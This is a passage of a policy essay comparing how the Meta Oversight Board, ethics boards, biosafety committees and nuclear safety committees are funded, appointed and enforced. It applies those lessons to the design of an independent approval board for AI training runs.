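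There is no public evidence that Meta cut the board's funding to punish it for a ruling. Meta even topped up the funding the year after the board rebuked it over changes to its fact-checking, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. But the funding can put pressure on members and staff without any threat from Meta, because they know when the money will run out and who will decide whether to renew it. The trust protects them well in the early years of a funding period and less well as the end approaches.

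The trust also does not pay for everything the board needs. Meta's own employees prepare case histories, answer the members' questions and maintain the software in which the board reviews cases. The bylaws let Meta vary these resources over time, subject to a loosely worded minimum. Platformer's sources said Meta had also been referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. An AI developer could similarly weaken an approval board by assigning too few engineers to explain a training run, even if it left the board's budget unchanged.

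More funders would make the board less dependent on Meta. The trust can accept gifts from other American donors, and its stated purpose now extends to content decisions on any online platform. According to Platformer, one option under discussion was for the trust to create a new entity to do similar work for other technology companies. But the trustees would need Meta's consent to form it, and other companies would have to volunteer for scrutiny they have so far avoided.

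### Paying a commercial ethics board

A company that wants to test a drug at 50 hospitals can ask 50 hospital boards to review the study, or it can pay one commercial ethics board to review it for all of them. Commercial boards typically charge a fee for the initial review and further fees for adding sites, approving amendments and checking on the study as it continues. The board keeps the first fee even if it rejects the study, but it earns the later fees, which can continue for years, only if it approves. The same company will probably also have other drugs to test.

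The business has grown quickly. Boards outside the research institutions made up only about 2% of American boards, but they handled nearly half of investigational drug reviews in 2021, according to GAO. Government policy probably helped commercial boards, which were already organised to serve many sites at once. Since 2018 NIH has required most of the multi-site studies it funds in the United States to use a single board, and a similar requirement under the Common Rule took effect in 2020 for most other federally funded studies.

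GAO also found that the industry had consolidated and that private-equity firms had invested in it. WCG and Advarra, the two largest companies, grew through mergers under private-equity owners. Such owners usually plan to sell a company at a higher price within several years, so they want it to grow fast, which an ethics board does by winning and keeping sponsors.

Ownership can create a more direct conflict. The New York Times reported that WCG had reviewed trials for one of its own owners. Federal rules bar board members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but this bar does not extend to the firm that runs the board. A WCG reviewer who owned no shares and never met the owner would still work for a company whose owner stood to gain from approval. The main American accreditation body for research review requires boards to separate their business from their ethical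 decisions, for example by keeping sales staff off the panels. However, accreditation is voluntary, and excluding sales staff does not change who owns the firm.

### Whether fees make a board worse

Lemmens and Freedman (2000), in *Ethics Review for Sale?*, argued that the fee itself is the problem, even if nobody can point to a bad decision. An ethics board acts much like a public authority, since it decides whether a researcher may expose other people to risk. The law bars judges from hearing cases in which they have a financial stake, without requiring proof of bias, because bias is hard to detect from outside and judges may not be aware of their own. A commercial board has a financial stake in nearly every case it hears, because its income depends on repeat clients.

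The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended for-profit boards in a 2006 *PLoS Medicine* debate with Lemmens and Carl Elliott, titled *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* He argued that universities have conflicts of interest too, because they earn money and prestige from the research their boards approve, and board members review the work of colleagues they will meet again. He added that no one had shown that commercial boards protected people less well. Commercial boards can also afford full-time staff and often decide faster, which matters to patients waiting for a treatment as well as to sponsors.

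GAO's 2023 study did not find that commercial boards were worse than others, but this is weak evidence in their favour, because federal agencies had not worked out how to measure whether any board protects the people in a study. GAO recommended that the agencies look into ways to do so.

Emanuel is right that university boards have conflicts, but applicants can leave a commercial board more easily. A drug company can hire a different one for its next trial. A professor who thinks the university's board is too strict usually can't take the study to another university, so the board itself loses nothing by saying no. Single-board rules have reduced this difference, because universities now often agree to rely on an outside board and may have several to choose from.

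### Shopping for a reviewer

A sponsor whose study is refused, or who expects a refusal, may try another board. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring sponsors and researchers to tell each board about any earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006, after comments persuaded it that switching boards to get approval was not common enough to justify a rule. That may be true, but boards would have had little evidence of the practice, because the second board may not know about the refusal and the first may never learn that the study went elsewhere.

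Sponsors can also shop for a board before any board has refused them. They talk to one another and learn which boards are quick and which ask for many changes. A sponsor that picks the quicker board breaks no rule and leaves no record of a refusal. Speed is a legitimate reason to choose a reviewer, since a month's delay can be costly for a company with a promising drug, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell a fast board from a lenient one.

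AI developers would have more leverage over a commercial reviewer than drug companies have. Hundreds of companies sponsor drug trials, so a large commercial board can survive losing almost any one of them. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. If a firm reviewed five of these companies for equal fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income, and the other four would notice why that client had left.

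### University committees and their overhead

Universities pay for biosafety committees and ethics boards as part of their general operating costs. Most members are professors who receive no extra pay for the work. The university employs the administrators who process applications and the safety officers who inspect laboratories. Many universities charge companies a few thousand dollars for the ethics review of an industry trial, but they generally do not charge researchers with federal grants.

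The government pays indirectly, through a percentage it adds to each grant for shared costs such as buildings, accounting and regulatory compliance. Since 1991 it has capped the administrative part of this percentage at 26% of most direct research costs. A university that has reached the cap gets no extra money for hiring another biosafety officer.

Under this arrangement, no single decision changes the committee's income, and a biosafety committee that rejects an experiment keeps the same staff. But the university loses money if a committee blocks a large grant, and researchers whose work is waiting complain to the same administrators who set the committee's budget.

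Neglect may be a more common problem. In *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services found that boards had too many studies to review, too little time for each and not enough expertise. Such a board can fail even if nobody pressures it, because tired members skim the documents, rely on the applicant's summary and put off checking how earlier studies turned out. The university can still report that its board reviewed everything.

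Federal decisions can also threaten the money universities use for review committees. In February 2025, NIH announced that it would pay a flat 15% for indirect costs, although some universities had negotiated rates above 50%. A federal court blocked the change in April. If it had gone ahead, universities would have had to find other money for their committees, because they would still have been required to have them.

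Some companies now sell biosafety reviews as well. A hospital that joins a gene therapy trial may need a biosafety committee for that trial and have little use for one afterwards. WCG and Advarra both offer to run such a committee, so a sponsor can buy the biosafety review and the ethics review from the same company.

A developer that funded an approval board from overhead would have to decide whether to include computing power in the board's share. Reviewers might want to run their own tests on a model before they let a training run continue, and those tests need the same chips that the research teams are using. If reviewers had to wait a long time for chips, the board would be underfunded even with generous salaries, and its published budget would not show the shortfall.

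### Nuclear plants and the fees they pay their regulator

A nuclear operator pays for its safety committees out of the plant's operating budget. Department heads serve on the plant review committee alongside their main jobs, for no extra pay. The operator also pays the outside consultants on its off-site committee. An idle reactor can cost a million dollars a day or more in lost electricity. The committees cost so little by comparison that an operator would gain little by cutting their budgets. Members feel pressure instead when they consider recommending a shutdown to the company that employs them.

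The operator also pays the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but on very different terms. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. In recent years it has charged an annual fee of a little over $5 million for each operating reactor, plus about $300 an hour for work on particular applications and inspections. Congress sets the budget, and the NRC publishes its fees every year after inviting public comment. An operator that dislikes an inspector's findings still owes the full amount, can lose its licence if it refuses to pay, and cannot switch to another regulator.

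Congress and the president can still use such fees to influence the agency. A 2019 law limits the annual charge for each reactor to roughly its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, so the NRC has less money when reactors close. In May 2025 an executive order told the agency to set fixed deadlines for its licensing decisions and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it can recover. The agency would then collect no more fees for a review that ran past its deadline.

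Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that help fund its review of new drugs, and the agency has committed to target times for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the finding, citing the agency's own data. If the finding is right, fees may distort a review when companies have bargained for speed as a group, even if no single company can withhold its fee.

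### Publicly funded and shared reviewers

Britain pays for much of its research ethics review from taxes. The Health Research Authority, a public body funded by the health department, runs the committees in England that review drug trials and most other research on National Health Service patients. Volunteers sit on the committees, and applicants pay nothing for the ethics review. A single favourable opinion covers sites throughout the United Kingdom. Applicants can appeal against a refusal or submit a new application, but the form includes a question about whether a committee has already rejected the same or a similar study. The FDA considered a similar disclosure but abandoned the idea.

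A government has interests of its own. British ministers want drug companies to bring more trials to the country, and in 2025 they set a target of cutting the set-up time for a trial to 150 days by March 2026. Ethics committees account for only part of that time, but they work for a system that ministers judge partly on its speed. A government that wanted its country to lead in AI could put similar pressure on a public approval board.

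Other European countries have kept applicants from choosing their reviewers. Since 2016 France has used a national system to assign each study at random to one of about 40 committees. Sweden does charge for reviews, but the government sets the fee and every application goes to one national authority, so the authority can't lose applicants to a competing reviewer.

Every American operator of a commercial nuclear plant pays dues to a private reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to evaluate each plant. The industry's mutual insurer considers these ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs the operator money. No operator hires its own evaluators, and none can easily leave the institute. But the institute keeps its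 ratings confidential, and its members could weaken it together if they all found it inconvenient. AI developers could set up something similar without waiting for a law, though they compete more fiercely than electric utilities and would be reluctant to let one another's engineers in.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Arrangements like the French and Swedish ones seem sensible, but they do not by themselves prove that changing how reviewers are paid changes what they report. The best direct evidence comes from pollution control. Many factories in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested an alternative with the regulator's help in a two-year experiment on 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

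About half of the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the same factories, and in the second year auditors could earn more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because the owners expected the regulator to learn the truth.

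The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the fixed fee or the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements would also be hard to copy in AI review. Engineers can measure the smoke from a chimney twice and compare the numbers, but if two reviewers disagree about whether it is safe to continue a training run, there may be no similar measurement to check them against. A lenient reviewer would therefore be harder to catch, which makes it more important to remove the incentive to be lenient.

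### What protects a board's income

Payment in advance protects a board from a sudden cut. Meta could not have withdrawn the money in the trust after a ruling it disliked, and neither could an AI developer that had paid for five years and then lost an argument about a training run. The protection weakens as the funding period nears its end, unless the payer renews early. If a developer had to settle the next period's funding at least two years before the current one ended, members would never be down to their last few months of money without knowing whether more was coming. Meta added money in May 2026, about 19 months before the earlier funding was due to run out, but it chose that date itself.

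A fixed budget protects a board from slow cuts but may soon become too small. OpenAI's agents completed far more research tasks in October 2026 than in March, and a board with a flat budget would have had to review faster-moving work with the same staff. A formula could address this by setting the board's income as a percentage of the developer's spending on computing power for research. At Meta, the board's budget shrank while the company's capital spending was very large, and a formula would have prevented that. The developer should not be able to change the percentage alone, and someone outside the company would have to check the spending figures.

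Advance payment and a standard price are not enough to protect a review if the developer can choose its reviewer. A commercial ethics board can have both and still depend on the sponsor for its next study. A company-specific board like Meta's does not compete with other boards for each review, but the company can replace it with something cheaper or more agreeable when a funding period ends. Only a rule imposed on the developer from outside, as in the French system, can remove that choice completely. Developers could partly remove it themselves by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the reviewers, as long as none of them could leave when it disliked the result.

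## Who appoints, renews and removes the members

A board with a secure income can still serve the interests of the institution it reviews if that institution chooses its members. Universities and nuclear operators appoint their own committees, under rules about who must have a seat. Meta's role is less direct. Oversight Board members propose new colleagues and trustees confirm them, but Meta appoints the trustees.

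### How someone joins the Oversight Board

Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta selected the first co-chairs and then worked with them to select the other initial members. The members now run their own recruitment. A committee of members interviews candidates, including some the public suggested through an online portal, and the full board votes on each one. Candidates who win a majority go to the trustees, who have 30 days to appoint or reject them.

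The process for co-chairs is similar. In *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, Carozza and San Martín announced that the members had selected Khaled Mansour as a co-chair and the trustees had appointed him. Two of the founding co-chairs, Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell, were staying on as ordinary members for their third and final terms. Since members can serve three terms of three years, people whom Meta chose in 2020 may still be ruling on posts on its platforms in 2029. An AI developer that picked the first members of an approval board could influence it for just as long, and those members would help choose their successors.

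Members are well protected once they are on the board. The trustees automatically renew anyone who has fulfilled their contract and wants to stay. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaching the code of conduct, and the bylaws rule out removal over content decisions. Two thirds of the board can propose a removal, but the trustees can also act without such a vote. The managers of the board's company need the individual trustees' consent to remove a member, but this is a second check only on paper because the same people hold both posts.

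The code is also rather broad. It disqualifies members over any matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission". The trustees would decide what meets that description, which could include a member criticising Meta too strongly.

### Meta's hold on the trustees

Under the Oversight Board's current trust agreement, Meta appoints three to six individual trustees and names one of them chair. It may not appoint a sitting board member. Trustees earn $200,000 a year and the chair $220,000, before adjustments for inflation.

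Under the Oversight Board's original 2019 agreement, most trustees served five-year terms. Around the end of each term, Meta had about six months in which it could tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason. Terms are now two years initially and three years after that. The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) includes the shorter terms but does not list them among its own changes, so they must date from one of the three amendments made in 2020. The board had not yet published a decision by then, so Meta did not shorten the terms in response to rulings it disliked.

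Today Meta can direct a trustee to resign during the last six months of any term. It can also do so in the opening months of a renewed term, but the number of months is misprinted in the published agreement as "sixtwelve (612) months", which looks like an unfinished edit from six to twelve. Meta can therefore dismiss a trustee without cause during 18 months of each renewed three-year term if twelve is correct, or during 12 months if six is correct.

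Meta can also remove a trustee at any time if someone has filed a police complaint accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct, even if the accusation hasn't been proven. The other trustees can remove a colleague by majority vote, with or without cause.

Meta does not appear to have used these powers to purge the trustees. The six serving in August 2023 were all still in office in June 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*, they include Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. Trustees like these have reputations that do not depend on Meta, and they might well resign publicly rather than remove a member on its behalf. The chair, the lawyer Stephen Neal, has closer ties to the industry because he is also a director of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to Meta. The agreement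 would let Meta appoint much more pliable trustees when these six leave.

### Whom the Oversight Board's rules keep out

The code bars anyone who works for Meta, close relatives of its directors and senior employees, and people in litigation against Meta, along with their lawyers. Shareholders only have to disclose their holdings, and only if they own at least 5% of a class of Meta's securities or if the holding is a significant part of their wealth. A 5% stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars, so in practice only the second test matters. The trustees decide what to do about disclosed holdings.

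The Oversight Board's rules are stricter about people who are suing Meta than about people who would lose money if its share price fell. One reason to exclude litigants is that they could use confidential case files against the company. But a developer that copied these rules could end up with a board that included its investors and excluded its most determined critics. The trustees cannot change the code's conflict-of-interest rules without Meta's consent, though Meta is not allowed to withhold it unreasonably.

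### University committees

The Common Rule does not specify who appoints the members of a research ethics board. At most universities, a senior research official appoints them, and that official is often also responsible for increasing the university's research income. Federal rules set no fixed terms and do not protect members from removal, so an official who finds a member troublesome can leave that person off the next year's list.

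The outsider's seat is also weaker than it seems. One person can fill both the non-scientist's seat and the seat for someone with no other tie to the institution, so a board of 15 professors and one retired teacher from the town would satisfy the rule. The board can also meet without its unaffiliated member, as long as a non-scientist attends.

The NIH guidelines are somewhat stricter for biosafety committees, whose outside members are meant to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A local public health officer would be a typical choice. The institution chooses these members too, but every year it must send NIH a list of all committee members with a short biography of each.

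Members of both kinds of committee must recuse themselves from reviewing a project if they have a conflict of interest, though they may still give information the committee asks for. The biosafety rule covers members who work on the project, expect to work on it or have a direct financial interest in it, but not a member whose closest colleague runs it.

### Nuclear committees

Nuclear operators have even more freedom to choose members. The plant manager typically appoints the plant review committee. Its members mostly report to that manager, and no seat is reserved for an outsider.

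The off-site committee is more independent. Under the NRC's older model licence terms, a senior nuclear executive appointed the members, who together had to have experience in fields such as nuclear engineering, metallurgy and radiation safety. People responsible for running the plant could be only a minority of the quorum. The operator also chooses any outside consultants, such as retired executives from other plants, and decides whether to invite them back.

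These rules keep the plant's managers from outvoting everyone else, but members from headquarters still work for the company that would bear the cost of a shutdown.

### Members with industry ties

An institution can get lenient reviews without deliberately filling a committee with sympathetic members. Some members may have money at stake or depend on the institution for their careers. Others may have no personal interest in the outcome but share the applicants' outlook.

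The best evidence on members' financial ties to companies comes from two surveys of academic ethics board members by Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues. In 2005 they surveyed 893 members at 100 institutions and got 574 anonymous replies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*, 36% of respondents had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year.

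Such a tie matters mainly when the board reviews the company's studies. Imaging Technology News reported that 78 members, or 15.1%, said at least one study had come before them from a company they had ties to or from one of its competitors. Nearly a third of the members with conflicts took part in the review anyway, according to the summary in *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure*. If that share refers to the 78, it is only about 25 people.

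Some members might not have known what was expected of them. Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts* describes a separate 2005 survey of board chairs, which found that a third of boards did not require voting members to disclose industry ties.

Campbell's team repeated its survey in 2014 and published the results in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015). Neither the share of members with industry ties nor the share of conflicted members who voted had changed significantly, according to 2 Minute Medicine. MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships* reports that a quarter voted despite a conflict, probably meaning a quarter of conflicted members, not of all members. By 2014 members were disclosing more of their ties, but nearly a third still did not know their board's conflict policy.

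Neither survey shows that these ties changed a decision. Most members in the 2005 survey thought their own ties would not change their decisions. Campbell said testing for such an effect would require examining studies that had gone wrong to see whether a relationship had played a part. The surveys do show that a recusal rule can be in force for decades without everyone following it. Disclosure seems to have been easier to improve than recusal, perhaps because members give up nothing by disclosing.

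### Colleagues and careers

A professor who owns no shares may still have reasons to approve a study. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American ethics boards for about two hours each. He found that some members had indirect financial conflicts because their colleagues or university stood to gain. Members might also want to help the researcher whose study they were reviewing, or be competing with that researcher. They often decided for themselves whether to step aside, and some with conflicts stayed for the discussion or voted.

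In both of Campbell's surveys, some members also said that their institution or department had pressed them to approve a study. The share who said this had fallen by 2014, according to *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015). Members may not report subtler pressure, such as worrying about what a dean will think when they come up for promotion.

Commercial boards can separate members from the business more cleanly. In *Research Ethics Boards*, Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006) described their own for-profit board in Canada, in reply to the critics of commercial boards in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* The owners had no vote, and the members were outside consultants who were paid the same for their time whether they approved or rejected a study. This protects each vote well, but it doesn't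 stop the owners from hiring fewer of the consultants who often reject studies.

### A shared outlook

Shared outlook is the hardest of these influences to regulate, because the members affected by it are sincere. Most evidence on it comes from researchers who have watched committees at work. The sociologist Laura Stark observed the meetings of three ethics boards for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that members relied heavily on their own board's past decisions, which she called local precedents. Two boards could therefore treat the same study differently, even though each was consistent with its own past decisions. Members also looked for signs of a researcher's character in the application, and took careful paperwork to suggest a careful person.

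Local precedents save time and make a board more predictable. They can also lead it to repeat an early mistake, especially when few members come from outside. Judging people by their paperwork would be a poor method for an AI approval board, since any large developer can produce flawless documents.

In *Regulating Human Research* (2020), the sociologist Sarah Babb describes how universities hired more professional staff to run their ethics boards after federal officials suspended research at several major institutions around the end of the 1990s. These administrators took over much of the work that volunteer professors had done. They are less likely than professors to see a study from the researcher's point of view, but they work for the university, and much of their job is to keep it out of trouble with regulators. An appointment rule that covers only board members therefore leaves out staff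 who may handle most of the cases.

### Why boards still need insiders

Nuclear committees consist mostly of insiders because insiders have useful, detailed knowledge of the plant. The head of maintenance may know that a particular valve sticks, or that crews tend to skip a step in a long procedure. An outside engineer might need months to learn this, and a lay member might never learn it. On a biosafety committee, a virologist can spot a risky combination of genes in a form that looks routine to the other members.

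Outsiders are freer to object but often lack the knowledge to do so. They can ask whether subjects will understand a consent form, but they will struggle to challenge a statistician who insists that a trial needs 400 patients or an engineer who says a design change is minor. They then have to trust an expert, and if all the experts work for the applicant, the outsiders' votes add little. The Oversight Board, which has no members from inside Meta, had a similar problem with cross-check.

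Insiders are also exposed to the risks they approve. A plant manager who approves a dangerous change may be nearby when it fails. This is less true of AI development, where much of the harm from a bad decision could fall on people who have never heard of the project.

### Choosing reviewers in a small field

Most people who know how to manage a very large training run learned it at one of a few companies. Many still work there or hold shares. University researchers are more independent, but some rely on the same companies for grants, computing power or early access to models. If an approval board excluded everyone with ties to these companies, it might be unable to tell a sound safety argument from a weak one. If it only required disclosure, some members would vote on decisions that could greatly change their own wealth.

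The recusal rules for university committees offer a partial solution, because they let people with a conflict answer questions without voting. A developer's engineers could explain a training run to the board and then leave the room. Some of the remaining members must know what to ask. These members could be former employees who sold their shares before joining, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell. They would also have to sell any shares in rival developers, since those might rise in value if the board refused approval. Broad index funds would need an exemption, or hardly anyone with a pension could serve.

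Members' career concerns are harder to deal with. A member who expects to look for work in two years may not want to offend one of the few possible employers. A single long term would remove the worry about renewal, and a ban on working for the developer for a few years afterwards would remove the prospect of a job there as a reward. But skills in this field date quickly, so the ban would deter mid-career people unless the board paid them while it lasted. The board would probably end up with more members near retirement, as off-site nuclear committees often do.

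Former AI developers who have sold their shares and waited out a ban may still regard a certain level of risk as normal because everyone they worked with did. A board could give some votes to people from other hazardous fields, such as reactor safety or virology, who have seen confident experts turn out to be wrong. These members would need technical staff who worked for the board, not the developer, and had the same protection from dismissal as the members.

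The developer should also not choose all these people itself. Meta's arrangement puts trustees between the company and the members, which slows the company's influence, but Meta still chooses the trustees. A developer could instead let a university, a scientific academy or a public body fill vacancies among the trustees. It could also let the trustees choose their own successors, though they would probably choose people much like themselves, and the developer would have chosen the first trustees.

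## What a decision binds and who enforces it

A well-funded, independent board achieves little if the institution can ignore it without consequences. Research ethics boards and biosafety committees can stop a project before it starts, and a university that defies them risks its federal grants. The Oversight Board can make Meta restore or remove a post, but no regulator enforces its rulings. Nuclear safety committees mostly give advice, though the regulator that inspects their plants can shut a reactor down.

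### What Meta must do after a ruling

When the Oversight Board rules on a post, Meta has seven days to comply by restoring it, removing it or putting it behind a warning screen. Meta may refuse only if complying could break the law. Its lawyers check each ruling that would keep a post online, and Meta can still block the post later if it receives a valid legal order. Meta cannot change the board's reasoning, but in some cases it gets about three days before publication to remove private details about the people involved.

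The seven days come at the end of a slow process. The board can take 90 days to select a case and aims to rule within 90 days of announcing it, so a user may wait more than six months for a post to reappear. By then, an election or protest the post was about may be over. A ruling also does not automatically apply to similar cases. Meta must look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity.

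Meta's Oversight Board can only make recommendations on anything broader than the post under review, and Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days. In a 2023 case, the board reviewed a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence. Meta followed the board's order to remove the video but declined its recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

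No regulator or court enforces either kind of decision. Meta's duty to obey comes from documents Meta agreed to, and the users whose posts are at stake have no obvious way to sue over them. If Meta disobeyed, it would face bad publicity and perhaps resignations from the board. That threat seems to have been enough to make Meta comply on individual posts, which cost it almost nothing to restore. The same threat would be a much weaker restraint on an AI developer whose board told it to abandon a training run that had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

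### The end of fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Users would instead write "community notes", which appear under a post if enough contributors who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, especially about immigration and gender. For less serious violations, it would wait for someone to report a post instead of searching for such posts automatically.

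These changes affected far more posts than the board has ever ruled on, and Meta made them without first asking the board for a policy advisory opinion. The board at first welcomed the plan to rethink fact-checking. It was much more critical on 23 April, when it published its first rulings to take account of the new rules. It wrote that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not disclosed what, if anything, it had done beforehand to assess their effect on human rights.

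The April rulings covered 11 cases. The board overruled Meta in some of them, and Meta had to take down three posts about Britain's anti-immigrant riots in the summer of 2024. But the board could not order Meta to bring back the old rules or the fact-checkers, whose American programme Meta had ended earlier that month. It could only recommend that Meta study how the changes affected vulnerable groups and whether community notes worked as well as fact-checking.

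The board never had much authority over fact-checking. Its June 2025 bylaws still list appeals against a fact-checker's "false" rating as something users may be able to submit in the future. Later in 2025 Meta asked the board which countries to leave out if it extended community notes abroad, but Meta had already decided to replace fact-checking with the notes.

An AI developer could give its board the same powers. The board might then be able to block the release of one model, but if the developer rewrote the safety rules for all its models, the board could only object.

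### Europe's certified dispute bodies

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives European users another option, which rests on law rather than a company's promise. They can take disputes over posts to private bodies that a national regulator has certified. The regulator must check that each body is independent of the platforms, including financially, and that its staff's pay does not depend on who wins. Certification lasts up to five years, and the regulator can withdraw it if the body stops meeting the conditions.

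The platforms bear most of the cost. A dispute body may charge users no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses normally owes the platform nothing. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 if the dispute is very complex.

Despite this legal standing, the decisions do not bind the platforms, because Article 21 of the Act denies the bodies the power to impose a settlement. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, and regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking its obligations under the Act. But a platform that engages in good faith and then rejects the decision has probably met this obligation, though the user can still go to court.

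*The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares the two models. Chu argues that the European bodies have a stronger claim to legitimacy because an outside authority certifies them, while the Oversight Board has ties to Meta and a narrow jurisdiction. Chu also faults the board for applying human rights law inconsistently and for failing to assess whether its decisions lead to real changes. The European bodies have no uniform standard for their decisions because they apply a mixture of national law and platform policies. Chu suggests that they adopt some of the board's better practices, such as publishing its reasoning, consulting outside groups and recommending policy changes.

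Chu makes a good case on independence, but the Oversight Board has more power over an individual post, because Meta has promised to obey it. The two models have also begun to overlap. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that Ireland's media regulator certified in 2024, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. For AI, a legislature could combine the strengths of both models by having a regulator certify each developer's board and making the board's refusals legally binding.

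### The one-way veto of an ethics board

Under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46.112), an institution's officials may not approve a study that its research ethics board has refused. They may still block a study that the board has approved, for example because it would cost too much or damage the institution's reputation. The FDA has a matching rule for the trials it regulates.

An AI developer could adopt this simple one-way veto without much difficulty. The chief executive could still cancel a training run the board had approved, but could not start one it had refused. Nobody would have to decide in advance which disagreements were important enough for the board to win.

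If the board refuses a study, it must give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond, and it can then reverse its decision. The federal rules create no higher body to hear an appeal. However, the head of a federal department can waive the Common Rule for particular research, so the government can override a refusal even though the university cannot. The rules also set no deadline for a decision, so a board can delay a study for months by repeatedly asking for changes, without ever refusing it.

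Under section 46.113, the board can suspend or end its approval after research begins if researchers are not following its requirements, or if the study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. It must promptly report its reasons to the researcher, university officials and the federal agency concerned. An AI approval board would need a similar power, because a model can acquire dangerous abilities during a training run that looked safe at the start. But the board would have to learn about those abilities in time, probably from the developer.

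Federal agencies can act against an institution that ignores its ethics board. Before the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will fund an institution's research on people, the institution must give a written assurance that it will follow the rules. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can attach conditions to this assurance or suspend it. The FDA can stop a board from approving new studies, stop current studies from enrolling more people and, in serious cases, disqualify the board.

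### Ellen Roche and Johns Hopkins

In 2001 federal officials used this power against Johns Hopkins University, one of the largest medical research institutions in the country. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, was a technician at the university's asthma centre in Baltimore. That spring she volunteered for an experiment run by Alkis Togias, a physician at the centre, to learn how healthy lungs keep their airways open when irritated. Volunteers would inhale hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals, and then a substance that narrows the airways.

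Doctors had once prescribed hexamethonium for high blood pressure, but it lost its American approval in 1972, and the FDA had never approved it for inhalation. The Hopkins ethics board asked Togias for more evidence that inhaling it was safe. He supplied a few published studies in which about 20 people had inhaled it, and the board approved the experiment. Reports from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but the board did not find them, and neither did Togias, partly because the online database he searched went back only to 1966.

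The first volunteer developed a cough that lasted about a week. Togias should have reported this promptly to the board, but he did not, and he went on with the experiment. Roche, the third volunteer, inhaled the drug on 4 May and had a cough the next day. She went into hospital on 9 May, where her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June.

Hopkins investigated and accepted responsibility for her death. On 19 July OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at the university's medical institutions, some 2,400 studies by contemporary counts. It made an exception for patients already in a study who would be worse off if their treatment stopped. Besides criticizing Togias's experiment, OHRP faulted the board for approving most studies without discussing them individually at its meetings and for having no minutes for many meetings.

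Hopkins called the suspension unwarranted and said it would harm patients. Within days OHRP let research resume under a plan to correct the problems, but many studies had to wait for a full board to review them again. Hopkins created more boards to handle the work. An outside panel commissioned by Hopkins later found that many people at the university had viewed oversight as a barrier to research and thought it should be kept to a minimum.

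The suspension got the university to make changes it could have made years earlier. But it also halted thousands of studies in which nobody had done anything wrong, so it was hard to keep in place for long. A regulator whose main penalty is this broad will probably use it only for scandals. A regulator of AI developers would also need smaller penalties, such as halting one training run or limiting a developer's computing power until it fixes a specific problem.

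### How often inspectors visit ethics boards

Even severe penalties deter little if officials rarely check for violations. The FDA inspects ethics boards that review research on drugs and other products it regulates, while the Office for Human Research Protections inspects those that review research conducted or supported by the Department of Health and Human Services. Both agencies oversee more than half of American boards. The Government Accountability Office examined the two agencies' inspections for fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

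| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | About 133 | About 7 |
| Usual size of the check | One or more inspectors read the files of up to 3 studies | A team of 8 to 10 reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and watches one or two board meetings |
| Results | 4% found violations serious enough for official action | 42% found that the ethics board had broken the rules |
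| Boards that had to accept restrictions | 8 | None |

In an average year, OHRP inspected less than 1% of the boards it oversees. The pandemic explains some of the gaps in the FDA's record, as its inspections fell from 100 in 2019 to 20 in 2021, but OHRP was already down to one inspection in 2018.

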